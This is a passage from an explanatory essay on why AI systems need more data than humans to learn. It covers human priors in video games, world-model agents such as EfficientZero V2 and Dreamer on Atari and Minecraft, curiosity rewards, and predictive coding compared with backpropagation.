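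Byrnes also thinks that something is missing, and he suggests looking for it in the brain. Brains keep learning throughout life, plan with a world model, and have circuits that look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He argues that no known algorithm could take in eighteen years of general experience and then learn to drive in thirty hours. This comparison gives both sides the same data, whereas he grants that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with a self-driving car's whole training. He has guessed that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch, although he bases this mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does.

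The opposing view is that most of the gap comes from priors, brain size and computation, and that no major discovery is needed to close it. People bring years of experience to every new task, while the networks they are usually compared with start from random numbers. Developers have had plenty of text and little reason to use it sparingly. The known ways to learn more from each example, such as repetition, ensembles and synthetic text, all require extra computation. If this view is right, AI with human sample efficiency will need more computing power than today's models, and Byrnes's graphics card will not be enough.

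The experiments with repeated text support part of this view. When researchers tuned a basic setting, weight decay, for scarce data, the best value was far from the customary one, so they had been missing easy gains. But the largest reduction so far in the data needed at a child's scale is about thirteenfold. Brain size adds little to this under the scaling law, and nobody has shown that the two reductions multiply.

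That leaves priors to explain most of the difference. The evidence from blind people and from the genome indicates that these priors can't consist mainly of stored sights or inherited parameters. They are most likely compact rules about how to build a brain, what to pay attention to and what to count as an error. Engineers would have to find these rules before they could give them to a machine, and Patel and Byrnes could fairly call them the missing part of the algorithm. The two sides disagree less on this point than they appear to, though they still differ over how strange the missing rules will look and how much computation they will need.

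In BabyLM, transformers with no special knowledge of language learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, so grammar gives little reason to expect an undiscovered learning algorithm. The reason to search for one is that the same models fail to learn other things, such as how to keep track of where a key is, predict what happens when someone drops a glass, and pick up a new task from a few examples.

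## Learning a video game in two hours

Most people can play an unfamiliar video game passably within minutes, partly because of what they already know and perhaps partly because of how they learn. Researchers can use games to separate the two by changing how a game looks while leaving its rules alone, or by giving a program some of a person's knowledge and measuring how fast it learns.

### Players without their usual clues

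*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a small game the researchers built, in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and opens a door. Players knew to use the arrow keys, but nobody told them the goal. They finished in 1.8 minutes on average. The researchers then made altered versions of the game with the same layout and shortest route, and gave each version to 120 new players.

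| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
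| Plain objects hidden among many similar blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | about 20 | 40 |

Two very general assumptions helped players more than knowing what a key is for. Players assumed that anything distinct from its background is worth visiting, and that things that look alike behave alike. When all the clues were missing, they wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because so many players gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

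Babies acquire these assumptions in roughly the order of their importance in the game. Two-month-olds already expect an object to move as a connected whole. Babies group things by similarity at three to five months, but can't recognise individual objects quickly until eighteen months or later. The most useful assumptions are therefore innate or learned very early.

For comparison, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on a smaller and easier game. It took about four million actions whether or not the objects were recognisable, because it had no prior knowledge of them. People needed about 3,000 actions with recognisable objects and 6,500 without. The program did slow down when similar things looked different, taking nearly twice as long. It used a convolutional network, which has a built-in prior that similar things look alike.

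Visual clues don't explain the whole difference between people and the program. With every clue hidden, people needed 20 minutes, or about 60,000 actions at 3,000 actions a minute. The program needed over sixty times as many for an easier game. Some of the remaining difference may come from prior knowledge, because these players still knew that objects fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

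Strong priors can also mislead people. In another small game, thirty players saw a robot and a princess, assumed the robot had to reach the princess, and went straight to her. Reaching her ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as the players did.

### A program with human assumptions

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tried the reverse and built human assumptions into a program called EMPA. It assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that all objects of a kind follow the same rules, that things happen when objects touch, and that a player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out.

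EMPA still has to learn which rules apply. With only ten kinds of object, its assumptions allow more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games. At the start it treats all of them as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to favour those that fit what it observes. If the player's character touches a red block and dies, EMPA can rule out every game in which red blocks are harmless. One observation can eliminate a huge number of games because EMPA assumes that the next red block will also kill the character.

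The program also explores by planning how to bring together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch, even if that takes a long journey. To win, it simulates possible moves in the version of the game it currently considers most probable and looks for intermediate goals, such as fetching a key before going to the door.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with every object shown as a plain coloured block. They measured how many levels a player completed and in how few steps. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games, and better than people on about two thirds of the 90. A standard deep reinforcement learning program, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. One of these games requires the player to push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000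 steps to solve two and did not solve the rest within a million.

EMPA needed curiosity and planning as well as knowledge about objects to produce this result. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its curiosity with random exploration, it failed to win many games, about as often as DDQN did. Removing parts of its planning had a similar effect. Random moves will almost never earn a reward that requires a player to do several things in the right order first.

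EMPA had two large advantages, though. It received a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to interpret a picture. Its assumptions also came from the same game-description language in which the games were written, so its prior fitted the test almost perfectly. The experiment shows that a good prior, Bayes' rule and planning can be enough to learn simple games at human speed, but not how a machine could acquire such a prior or whether the method would work in a messier world. *Tycho* (2026) applies a related idea to the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, where its agents generally scored higher when they wrote their own models of the puzzle as computer code.

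### How a program practises in a world model

EMPA's description of a game is a world model, a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. Most world models today are neural networks that learn from screen images and have no built-in representation of objects. Reinforcement learning that uses a world model is called model-based. Model-free methods, such as DDQN, instead adjust their behaviour directly from rewards in real play.

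EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of the model-based kind. It begins by playing badly and storing the screens, its actions and the rewards. One part of its network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, called a state. Another part takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. Training compares these predictions with what happened in the stored play, up to five steps ahead, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors.

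Two further parts of the network learn how to play. The policy gives each possible action a probability. The value is an estimate of all the reward still to come from a state, with later rewards counting for less. Before every real move, the program uses the policy to pick up to eight candidate actions. It then runs sixteen short simulations in the world model, concentrating on the more promising candidates. For three imagined moves, it estimates the total as

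r₁ + g × r₂ + g² × r₃ + g³ × V

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the predicted rewards, V is the value of the state after the third move, and g is a discount slightly below one.

Suppose g is 0.9, lower than the program's actual setting, and the program has to choose between left and right. Going right should bring one point at once, then nothing for two moves, and lead to a state with a value of 2. That comes to 1 + 0.729 × 2, or about 2.5. Going left should bring one point on the third move and lead to a state with a value of 5, which comes to 0.81 + 0.729 × 5, or about 4.5. The program therefore goes left, even though going right would bring a point sooner.

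It then updates its policy to make the actions that did well in the search more likely. The next search starts from better candidates, and its results improve the policy again. Every real move also adds to the stored experience and helps correct the world model.

The program also repeats the search on old experience. The rewards that followed a move early in training may be low only because the program played badly afterwards, so a new search with the current policy gives a better estimate of what the situation was worth. Early in training, the program relies more on the rewards it actually received, because the world model is still too inaccurate. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes the purpose of all such methods as moving trial and error out of the real environment, which then only has to supply data for the world model.

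### The Atari results

The usual test of these methods is Atari 100k, a set of 26 games from the 1970s and 1980s. A program may take 100,000 actions in each game, which amounts to 1.85 hours of play. Researchers rescale the scores so that random play counts as 0 and a human reference score as 1:

(program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

In 2024 EfficientZero V2 reached a median of 1.29 across the games and beat the human score in 15 of them. People still scored higher in Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest.

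| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455 | 16,058 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Breakout suits a program because the ball bounces predictably and every brick brings points. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who has to find stolen goods and return them to the right places, so useful rewards come only after long sequences of actions. In Freeway, the player scores a point by getting a chicken across a busy road. EfficientZero V2 scored zero, the same as random play. A world model can't predict the reward for crossing if the chicken has never reached the other side.

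The human scores come from professional game testers who had practised each game for about two hours. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that programs described as superhuman have beaten only people with this little practice. Experienced players score far higher. A person with two hours of practice is still a sensible opponent for comparing sample efficiency, and the program's result is impressive because it had none of the person's earlier experience. But people make much of their progress in the first few minutes, and they would probably win more of the games if the limit were ten minutes.

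Later results show that a world model isn't the only way to reach this level. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (August 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues used several model-free networks, each of which evaluates actions that another has chosen. This makes a network less likely to keep overrating an action because of its own mistakes. They reported beating the human score in 14 of the 26 games, with a median of 1.045. That is below the median of EfficientZero V2, which their comparison left out. Most of these programs learn each game separately. In *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), a single network that learned all the games reached a mean of 1.10, although a few games like Breakout can raise a mean considerably.

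*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) tested general AI models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 Atari games, pausing the game while they worked out each move. For 16 of the games, the researchers could also test a program trained for that one game, and these programs came first in 14. The general models often misjudged which way an object was moving, and some kept repeating the same actions regardless of what happened on the screen. Newer models have since replaced them and may do better. The test measured skill rather than sample efficiency, because the general models had no training on the games. Even so, the result suggests that pretraining on so much text and so many pictures had not given them the simple expectations about moving objects that people bring to a game.

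A high score is also weak evidence of what else a player could do with the same knowledge. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* conjectured that a competent Frostbite player could switch to a different goal with little or no further practice. Tsividis and colleagues give the example of a child who decides to lose as quickly as possible. A program with a good world model could in principle switch goals too, by planning with a new reward. EfficientZero V2 would first have to relearn its policy and values, because both depend on the original score.

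### Minecraft from recordings

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed the Dreamer programs, which use a world model mainly for practice. DreamerV3, from 2023, learned its policy from imagined sequences of fifteen steps, so it could choose real moves without a search. Its median score on Atari 100k was only 0.49. But it used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, and it was the first program to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without human demonstrations. To mine a diamond, a player first has to gather wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and make better tools.

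Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025, did this without playing the game during training. Its training data was about 2,500 hours of video of people playing, with their mouse movements and keypresses. First it learned to predict how the picture would change after each action. Next it learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards from labels that marked events such as picking up an item. Then it practised inside the world model, where reinforcement learning strengthened the actions that led to reward. When it finally played the real game, it found diamonds in some attempts, but fewer than one in a hundred.

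The recordings amounted to about a hundredth of the data that an earlier OpenAI program had used. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' actions, the world model still learned most of what it had learned with actions for all of them. A machine could therefore learn much about how the world works from ordinary video, and use a small amount of labelled experience to connect that knowledge with its own actions.

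Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. People also learn games by watching others, but nobody needs to watch that much to find a diamond. The players in the recordings already knew what to do, so Dreamer 4 didn't have to find the first reward by itself, which EfficientZero V2 failed to do in Freeway.

### Curiosity and innate rewards

Evolution may have solved this problem by giving animals innate rewards. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, argued in an interview with Patel that evolution's main contribution to human learning may be a set of innate reward functions, which are rules that determine how much reward an event brings. Hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure in other people's company could all work this way, directing a child towards useful experiences long before the child could know why they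 were useful.

A genome has room for many such rules, which could also help explain the early priors in Dubey's experiment. For example, a baby who finds distinct, moving things rewarding to look at will quickly collect a lot of data about objects.

The best evidence from machines comes from games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must cross a room full of dangers to reach a key before scoring any points. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human reference score in all 57 games of a larger Atari collection, including this one. It added a reward for novelty to the game's points. Part of the novelty reward depended on how different a screen was from earlier ones in the same attempt, and another part shrank as similar screens became familiar over all of training. The novelty reward encouraged the program to keep visiting new places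 even when it wasn't scoring.

But Agent57 needed almost 80 billion frames of play, or about 42 years at 60 frames a second. In 2022 DeepMind reduced this to 390 million frames, which is still 75 days. So curiosity rewards let agents learn games that earlier ones couldn't, but they didn't bring sample efficiency close to the human level.

Byrnes has written extensively about innate reward functions, but doubts that they explain much of the gap in sample efficiency. He attributes most of the gap to a form of model-based reinforcement learning that brains use but nobody has yet discovered. The 42 years of play that Agent57 needed support his doubt. The EMPA experiments support a middle position, because the program needed both curiosity and a good model to learn at human speed. Its curiosity was about what happens when two kinds of object meet, which is much more informative than whether a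 screen looks new. A program can only have this kind of curiosity if it already divides the world into objects.

Designing innate rewards would also take engineers work. Evolution tested such rewards over hundreds of millions of years, with each animal's life as a single trial. A simple reward for novelty is easy to write down, but the rewards that make a baby attend to faces and voices may be much harder to specify, and finding them by automatic search could take a lot of computation.

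### What imagined practice costs

World models also take a lot of computation. EfficientZero V2 makes about one training update per real action, and each update uses 256 stored moments, so it goes over each moment 256 times on average. If it repeats a search of sixteen simulations each time, it takes about 400 million imagined steps for 100,000 real actions, or about 4,000 per action.

Byrnes wants to count this practice too, along with repeated readings of the same text. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, which trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only a hundred real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns.

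The Atari numbers support Byrnes. A player in Atari 100k takes about fifteen actions a second, so matching EfficientZero V2 in real time would require 60,000 imagined steps a second. Nobody can do that deliberately. Brains replay memories, sometimes faster than the original events, but there is no good evidence that they practise on anything like this scale, and Byrnes finds it implausible. If he is right, people learn these games with far less imagined practice, deliberate or not, and the world models in today's programs are a poor guide to how people learn.

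Engineers may still find extra computation worthwhile when real experience is slow, expensive or dangerous to collect, as with a robot that might break something. In programming, a computer can easily run the real code and check the result. AI companies have therefore had little need for learned world models when training language models to write code, and have mostly used model-free methods.

More computation doesn't always improve learning. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, started from a strong model-free program, BBF, whose average over the middle half of its Atari 100k scores was 0.84. When they combined five copies of its network, the average rose to 0.96, using about eight times the computation. When they instead made one network about five times larger, the average fell to 0.72, using fourteen times the computation.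 *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020) similarly found that a moderate amount of planning before each real move gave the best performance.

Training in a world model has also become faster. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) timed three programs training on Breakout with the same graphics card. An older one, DIAMOND, took 75 hours, and the new one took 17. At the card's rated power of 350 watts, 17 hours of training uses about 6 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A human brain uses less than 0.04 kilowatt-hours in 1.85 hours of play, about 160 times less. Programs now need about as much play as a person to reach the human reference score in many Atari games, but they still use far more energy.

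## How synapses learn from errors: predictive coding and backpropagation

All the neural networks in the last two sections, from the BabyLM entries to EfficientZero V2, learned by backpropagation. Brains may need less data partly because their synapses follow a better learning rule, and engineers could copy such a rule without first finding out what priors a child has. Any learning rule for a large network has to determine which connections should change, and by how much, to reduce an error. This problem, called credit assignment, is hard because the error appears at the output, many steps away from most of the connections.

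### How backpropagation assigns credit

Backpropagation calculates how a slight change to each parameter would affect the network's error, using one pass forwards through the network and one pass backwards. Getting the same information by changing one parameter at a time would take a separate run of the network for every parameter. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986.

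A chain of three units can show the method. The input feeds a hidden unit through one weight (a parameter that sets the strength of a connection), and the hidden unit feeds the output through another. Suppose the input is 1, both weights are 1 and the target is 2. The hidden unit and the output are then both 1, so the output is too low by 1.

The backward pass starts from that error. The second weight changes in proportion to the output error times the hidden unit's activity, which is 1 × 1. The algorithm then multiplies the output error by the second weight to get the hidden unit's share of the error, also 1. The first weight changes in proportion to this share times the input, again 1 × 1. A learning rate of 0.1 scales down each change, so both weights rise to 1.1 and the output rises to 1.21.

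### Why brains may not use it

Real synapses seem to change mainly according to the activity of the two neurons they connect. Whittington and Bogacz (2017) pointed out in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* that in backpropagation, the change also depends on neurons and weights elsewhere. In the chain, the change in the first weight depends on the second weight and the output error, although the first connection has no contact with either.

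The backward pass also uses every forward weight in reverse. A synapse carries signals in only one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that keep matching the forward ones as both change. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found that networks can learn with fixed, random feedback weights instead, but this method has worked poorly on large collections of photographs.

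Backpropagation also has a timing problem. Each neuron has to keep a record of its forward activity until the error arrives, and the error must not disturb that activity. Then all the layers change their weights together. Brains have no known clock that could separate these phases, and new input arrives constantly.

In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) still think that the brain uses some form of backpropagation. Researchers have recorded responses in humans, monkeys, mice and birds when a stimulus differs from the expected one. Max and colleagues argue that if the cortex has neurons that signal errors, it should make full use of them for learning. Their simulated cortex has separate populations of error neurons and learns continuously, without phases.

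### How predictive coding works

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed a predictive coding model in 1999 to explain responses in the visual cortex. In it, higher areas predict the activity of lower areas, and the lower areas send back only the errors in those predictions. Predictive coding networks for machine learning usually predict in the opposite direction, from a picture to a label, with each layer predicting the activity of the next.

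Every unit has an activity and an error, which is the difference between its activity and the prediction it receives. For the chain, with input x, hidden activity h, output y and weights w₁ and w₂, the total prediction error is

E = ½(h − w₁x)² + ½(y − w₂h)²

To learn, the network holds the input at 1 and the output at the target, 2. The hidden unit starts at its predicted value, 1, so the whole error is at the output and E is 0.5. The weights stay fixed for now, but the hidden unit's value can change. As it rises, its own error grows and the output error shrinks. It settles at 1.5, where both errors are 0.5 and E has fallen to 0.25.

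The weights change only after this, each in proportion to the activity entering the connection times the error at the other end. For the first weight this is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and for the second it is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Each synapse needs only information available at its two ends.

The hidden unit's compromise follows from Bayes' rule, as did the best estimate in the earlier reaching experiment. The formula for E treats every prediction as equally uncertain, so here the unit settles halfway between 1 and 2.

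Predictive coding doesn't answer every biological objection. The output error influences the hidden unit through a feedback connection that has to match w₂, and settling and learning are still separate steps. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) reply that both connections between two neurons change by the same amount, so weights that start equal stay equal. If the weights start unequal, the difference can fade as old connections decay. They also cite evidence that weights can change while activity is still settling.

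### Why settling first can help

In the chain, settling first has no obvious benefit, because a single output can only move towards the target or away from it. For years researchers treated the movement of hidden units as a side effect and tried to suppress it to bring predictive coding closer to backpropagation. Song and colleagues argued that this movement makes the method better. Under the principle they called prospective configuration, the network first finds the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to produce it.

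In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should lower its expectation of the sound and keep its expectation of the smell, but both depend on the same hidden unit.

Suppose the sight of the river has strength 1 and all three weights are 1, so the bear expects sound and smell at strength 1. The targets are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. In predictive coding, the hidden unit settles at two thirds. The smell is now stronger than the hidden unit predicts, so the weight from the hidden unit to smell increases. This offsets most of the drop in expected smell caused by lowering the shared weight.

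| Change, before scaling by a small learning rate | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from sight to hidden unit | −1 | −0.33 |
| Weight from hidden unit to sound | −1 | −0.44 |
| Weight from hidden unit to smell | 0 | +0.22 |
| Expected sound | −2 | −0.78 |
| Expected smell | −1 | −0.11 |

With backpropagation, the expected smell falls half as much as the expected sound, while with predictive coding it falls only a seventh as much. More practice would correct the expected smell in either case, but an animal may have to act on its expectations before then.

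Song and colleagues tested the idea on standard machine learning tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each method separately. Predictive coding learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer image classifier, and its advantage was larger in deeper networks. It also did better with few training examples, when the meaning of the categories kept changing, and in three simple reinforcement learning tasks. When training alternated between two sets of clothing pictures, predictive coding led to less forgetting of the set not currently in use.

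Batch size, the number of examples a network averages over before each update, made a large difference to backpropagation. Averaging smooths out erratic changes, and predictive coding needed it less. This could matter a great deal for brains, because an animal has to learn from one experience at a time. It matters less for AI companies because they can train on large batches, such as GPT-3's, which contained up to 3.2 million tokens.

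Predictive coding also reproduced a result from human motor learning. People moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After trials without forces, some of them had a trial that combined the red background with the force previously paired with blue, and this changed how they later moved on a blue background. In the predictive coding network, the familiar force activated the hidden unit for the blue context during settling, so its weights could change. Backpropagation did not change those weights because the unit was inactive. This is only weak evidence for the principle, because Bayesian models had already explained the same behaviour.

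### Target alignment

Target alignment measures how directly an update moves the outputs towards their targets. It is the cosine of the angle between the output error and the change in the outputs. A value of 1 means the outputs move straight towards the targets, and 0 means they move at right angles to that direction. In the bear example, target alignment is 0.89 with backpropagation and 0.99 with predictive coding. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) uses the same small network with a larger error, a target of −1 instead of the bear example's 0. There, alignment is still 0.89 with backpropagation but only 0.93 with predictive coding.

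To find out where the difference comes from, they analysed deep linear networks, which have several layers but only multiply and add. For very small updates, the outputs change in proportion to

backpropagation: Σ aₗ Mₗ r

predictive coding: Σ bₗ Mₗ S⁻¹ r, where S = Σ Mₗ

The sums run over all the layers of weights, and r is the list of output errors. The matrix Mₗ describes how a correction made in layer l spreads to the outputs through the weights above it. The numbers aₗ and bₗ depend on the activity entering the layer and, unlike a matrix, can't change the direction of a correction. In the bear example, the matrix for the first weight spreads any correction equally over sound and smell.

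Predictive coding contains an extra factor, S⁻¹, which undoes the combined effect of these matrices. If bₗ is the same for every layer, S and S⁻¹ cancel, and the outputs move straight towards their targets. In the bear example, bₗ is 1 for the first layer and two thirds for the second. Making the second layer learn one and a half times as fast corrects for this difference, so the expected smell doesn't change. Oliviers and colleagues proved that suitable learning rates for each layer always give a linear network perfect alignment on a single example.

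Their theory predicts the largest advantage in networks that are deep, narrow or already trained. Each extra layer adds a matrix that can distort the correction. Narrow layers lose some directions, and training tends to strengthen some directions and weaken others. The researchers imitated the effect of training by altering random weights, so this part of the prediction still needs to be tested on trained networks.

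The complete training runs used linear networks with only 20 units in each layer. With one hidden layer, predictive coding needed fewer examples than backpropagation. With eight hidden layers, it was clearly best only when the starting weights kept activity at about the same level from layer to layer. Perfect alignment on single examples sped up the start of training only a little. A more elaborate correction for batches of 64 sped it up much more, but it requires information that a synapse doesn't have.

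The same ranking appeared in a small nonlinear network that compressed and reconstructed handwritten digits. Predictive coding with the batch correction learned fastest, followed by ordinary predictive coding. Both versions of backpropagation were slower, including one with a similar correction. However, the linear experiments used plain gradient descent, whereas developers of language models use optimisers that already rescale the update to each parameter. Natural gradient descent, a method from the 1990s, also provides perfect alignment, but it usually requires too much computation for large networks. Predictive coding might provide part of the same benefit with less computation.

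### Looking for error signals in the brain

In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) at Meta and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris looked for backpropagation in recordings of human brains. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) from eight people who each saw 10,000 photographs, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity, from four people who saw 22,500 images.

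The researchers showed pictures to DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, and recorded each layer's activity and the error signals that backpropagation sent back through it. They then fitted linear models to predict brain responses from the activity and, separately, from the error signals, and tested them on images left out of the fitting. If the brain used backpropagation, each layer's error signals should predict responses in the same brain areas as that layer's activity. Those responses should also come later, starting in the highest areas and moving down.

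As in earlier studies, forward activity in early layers resembled early visual areas and peaked first, while activity in deeper layers resembled higher areas and peaked later. The error signals also predicted brain responses that the forward activity did not explain, mostly in higher visual areas and from half a second after the image appeared. But the error signals did not match the brain in the expected order. Early visual areas best matched error signals from deep layers, and the error signals from all layers peaked at the same time. The error signals of seven other vision models also predicted brain responses.

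This is evidence against the brain running a straightforward copy of backpropagation, but both instruments have limits. fMRI tracks slow changes in blood oxygen, and MEG is fast but locates activity poorly. Neither can separate the layers within a piece of cortex, where Max and colleagues place their error neurons, or detect a change in a single synapse. The MEG analysis used 30 measurements a second, so a very fast backward sweep could seem to reach all areas at once. The relation between brain area and model layer was also weak, with a correlation of −0.27 for the error signals. People looking at photographs may not be learning very much, or may be learning from different errors than DINOv3 does.

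Raugel and colleagues mention predictive coding as one alternative, but the study didn't test it. Once a predictive coding network has settled, errors pass from layer to layer in the same pattern as in backpropagation. The mismatch in location could therefore be evidence against some versions of predictive coding too. Simultaneous errors are less surprising, though, in a network whose layers settle together.

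Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026) provide more direct support for local learning in *Local learning is all you need*. They trained networks on video so that each level predicted its own future input and learned only from its own errors. The networks matched or exceeded two standard vision models, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, in similarity to human visual cortex, clearly winning 7 of 14 comparisons and losing none. But versions trained with backpropagation through all the levels were also very similar to the brain, and two versions closer to Rao and Ballard's model did worse than the standard models. Similarity to the brain is therefore weak evidence of which learning rule the brain uses.

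### The largest networks so far

Predictive coding has been hard to scale up. In networks deeper than about seven layers, most of the error stays near the output, and the early layers receive almost nothing to learn from. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reported that, on a dataset of 100,000 small photographs, a network with 15 hidden layers performed nearly as well as one trained with backpropagation. Another group has trained networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple images of digits and clothing. In October 2025, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) stated that it was still unknown whether standard transformers could learn through predictive coding.

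*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, June 2026) reported the largest image experiment, in which a ten-layer network was trained on 1.28 million full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from the network's five best guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained with backpropagation. Training took 18 days on one graphics processor, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. A faster version took ten days and had an error rate of 14.02%. The researchers expect better code to shorten these times.

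In November, *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) applied predictive coding to language. Salvatori and Forasassi connected the last hidden layer of a short network to the first, so that activity could loop through the network many times. The error has only a few layers to cross, however many times the activity loops. They trained a looped transformer with 8.7 million parameters on 48 million tokens of text and measured its performance by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 111 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 111 equally likely tokens.

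| Network and test | Predictive coding | Same network, standard gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ten layers, ImageNet, error in five guesses | 13.23% | 12.20% |
| Looped transformer, simple stories, perplexity | 12.96 | 13.33 |
| Looped transformer, Wikipedia articles, perplexity | 110.83 | 112.59 |

The transformer is tiny by current standards, and Salvatori and Forasassi compared it with another looped network, not with an ordinary transformer. Each training step took 150 rounds of an inner calculation for the stories and 400 for Wikipedia. The looped design seems better suited to puzzles. A version with only 105,000 parameters solved 85.7% of a set of hard Sudokus at the first attempt. It solved 99.3% when it tried 1,024 versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and kept its most confident answer.

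Both of these large experiments gave up much of what Song and colleagues consider the main advantage. They pushed the output very slightly towards the target instead of holding it there, so the hidden units hardly moved and the updates came close to those of backpropagation. In tests on shrunken ImageNet photographs, Kerjan and colleagues found that the best of these gentle methods clearly beat moving the output directly towards the target, partly because the gentle method let them choose a measure of error suited to classification. So the results from the largest networks show that a method from neuroscience can nearly match backpropagation, but they don't show that prospective configuration makes a large network learn from less data.

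### Whether machines should borrow the rule

Brains have to use local information because a synapse has no access to weights elsewhere in the network. A graphics processor can access those weights, store old activity and run separate phases. It can therefore calculate backpropagation's updates exactly, and settling only adds computation. Some researchers have reduced this extra computation considerably, but a local rule has little value in itself for a machine that can use global information.

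The better alignment would still be worth having in large networks, but it may not last there. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proves that predictive coding's updates approach those of backpropagation as a linear network becomes much wider than it is deep, under conditions that keep training stable. The relative difference shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. Tests on image networks and small transformers agreed with the theory, but they lasted only 100 training steps because settling took so long.

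Large language models are much wider than they are deep. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide, so its width is 128 times its depth. Predictive coding would therefore probably change its weights in almost the same way as backpropagation. Oliviers and colleagues likewise found that predictive coding's advantage is largest in deep, narrow networks, though Rafal Bogacz is an author of both papers. A different way of scaling the weights might preserve more of the advantage, but nobody has found one that also keeps large networks stable. Language models train on far more data than children receive, and the experiments so far give little reason to think that changing the learning rule alone would remove much of that gap.

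Neuroscientists have more reason to welcome the result, because it suggests how a brain could approximate backpropagation with local changes. Innocenti and colleagues note that the cortex is also arguably much wider than it is deep, with thousands of synapses per neuron and only six layers. If the brain does approximate backpropagation, its learning rule may give it little advantage over machines, and its sample efficiency would have to come mostly from other sources, such as its priors.

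Predictive coding may be more practical on analogue chips. Electrical circuits can settle into a low-energy state by themselves, as a weight on a spring comes to rest, so the slow part of the method could become fast and use little energy. Song and colleagues expect this to make such networks faster than backpropagation, but Kerjan and colleagues think it is unclear whether predictive coding would run efficiently on such hardware. For a wide network, any gain would probably be in speed and energy use, not in sample efficiency.

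## Learning new things without losing old ones

Continual learning is the ability to keep learning new things after initial training without losing old ones. A learner that meets new tasks for years needs this ability, whatever rule its synapses follow. People learn this way all their lives, but neural networks do it badly.

### How a network forgets

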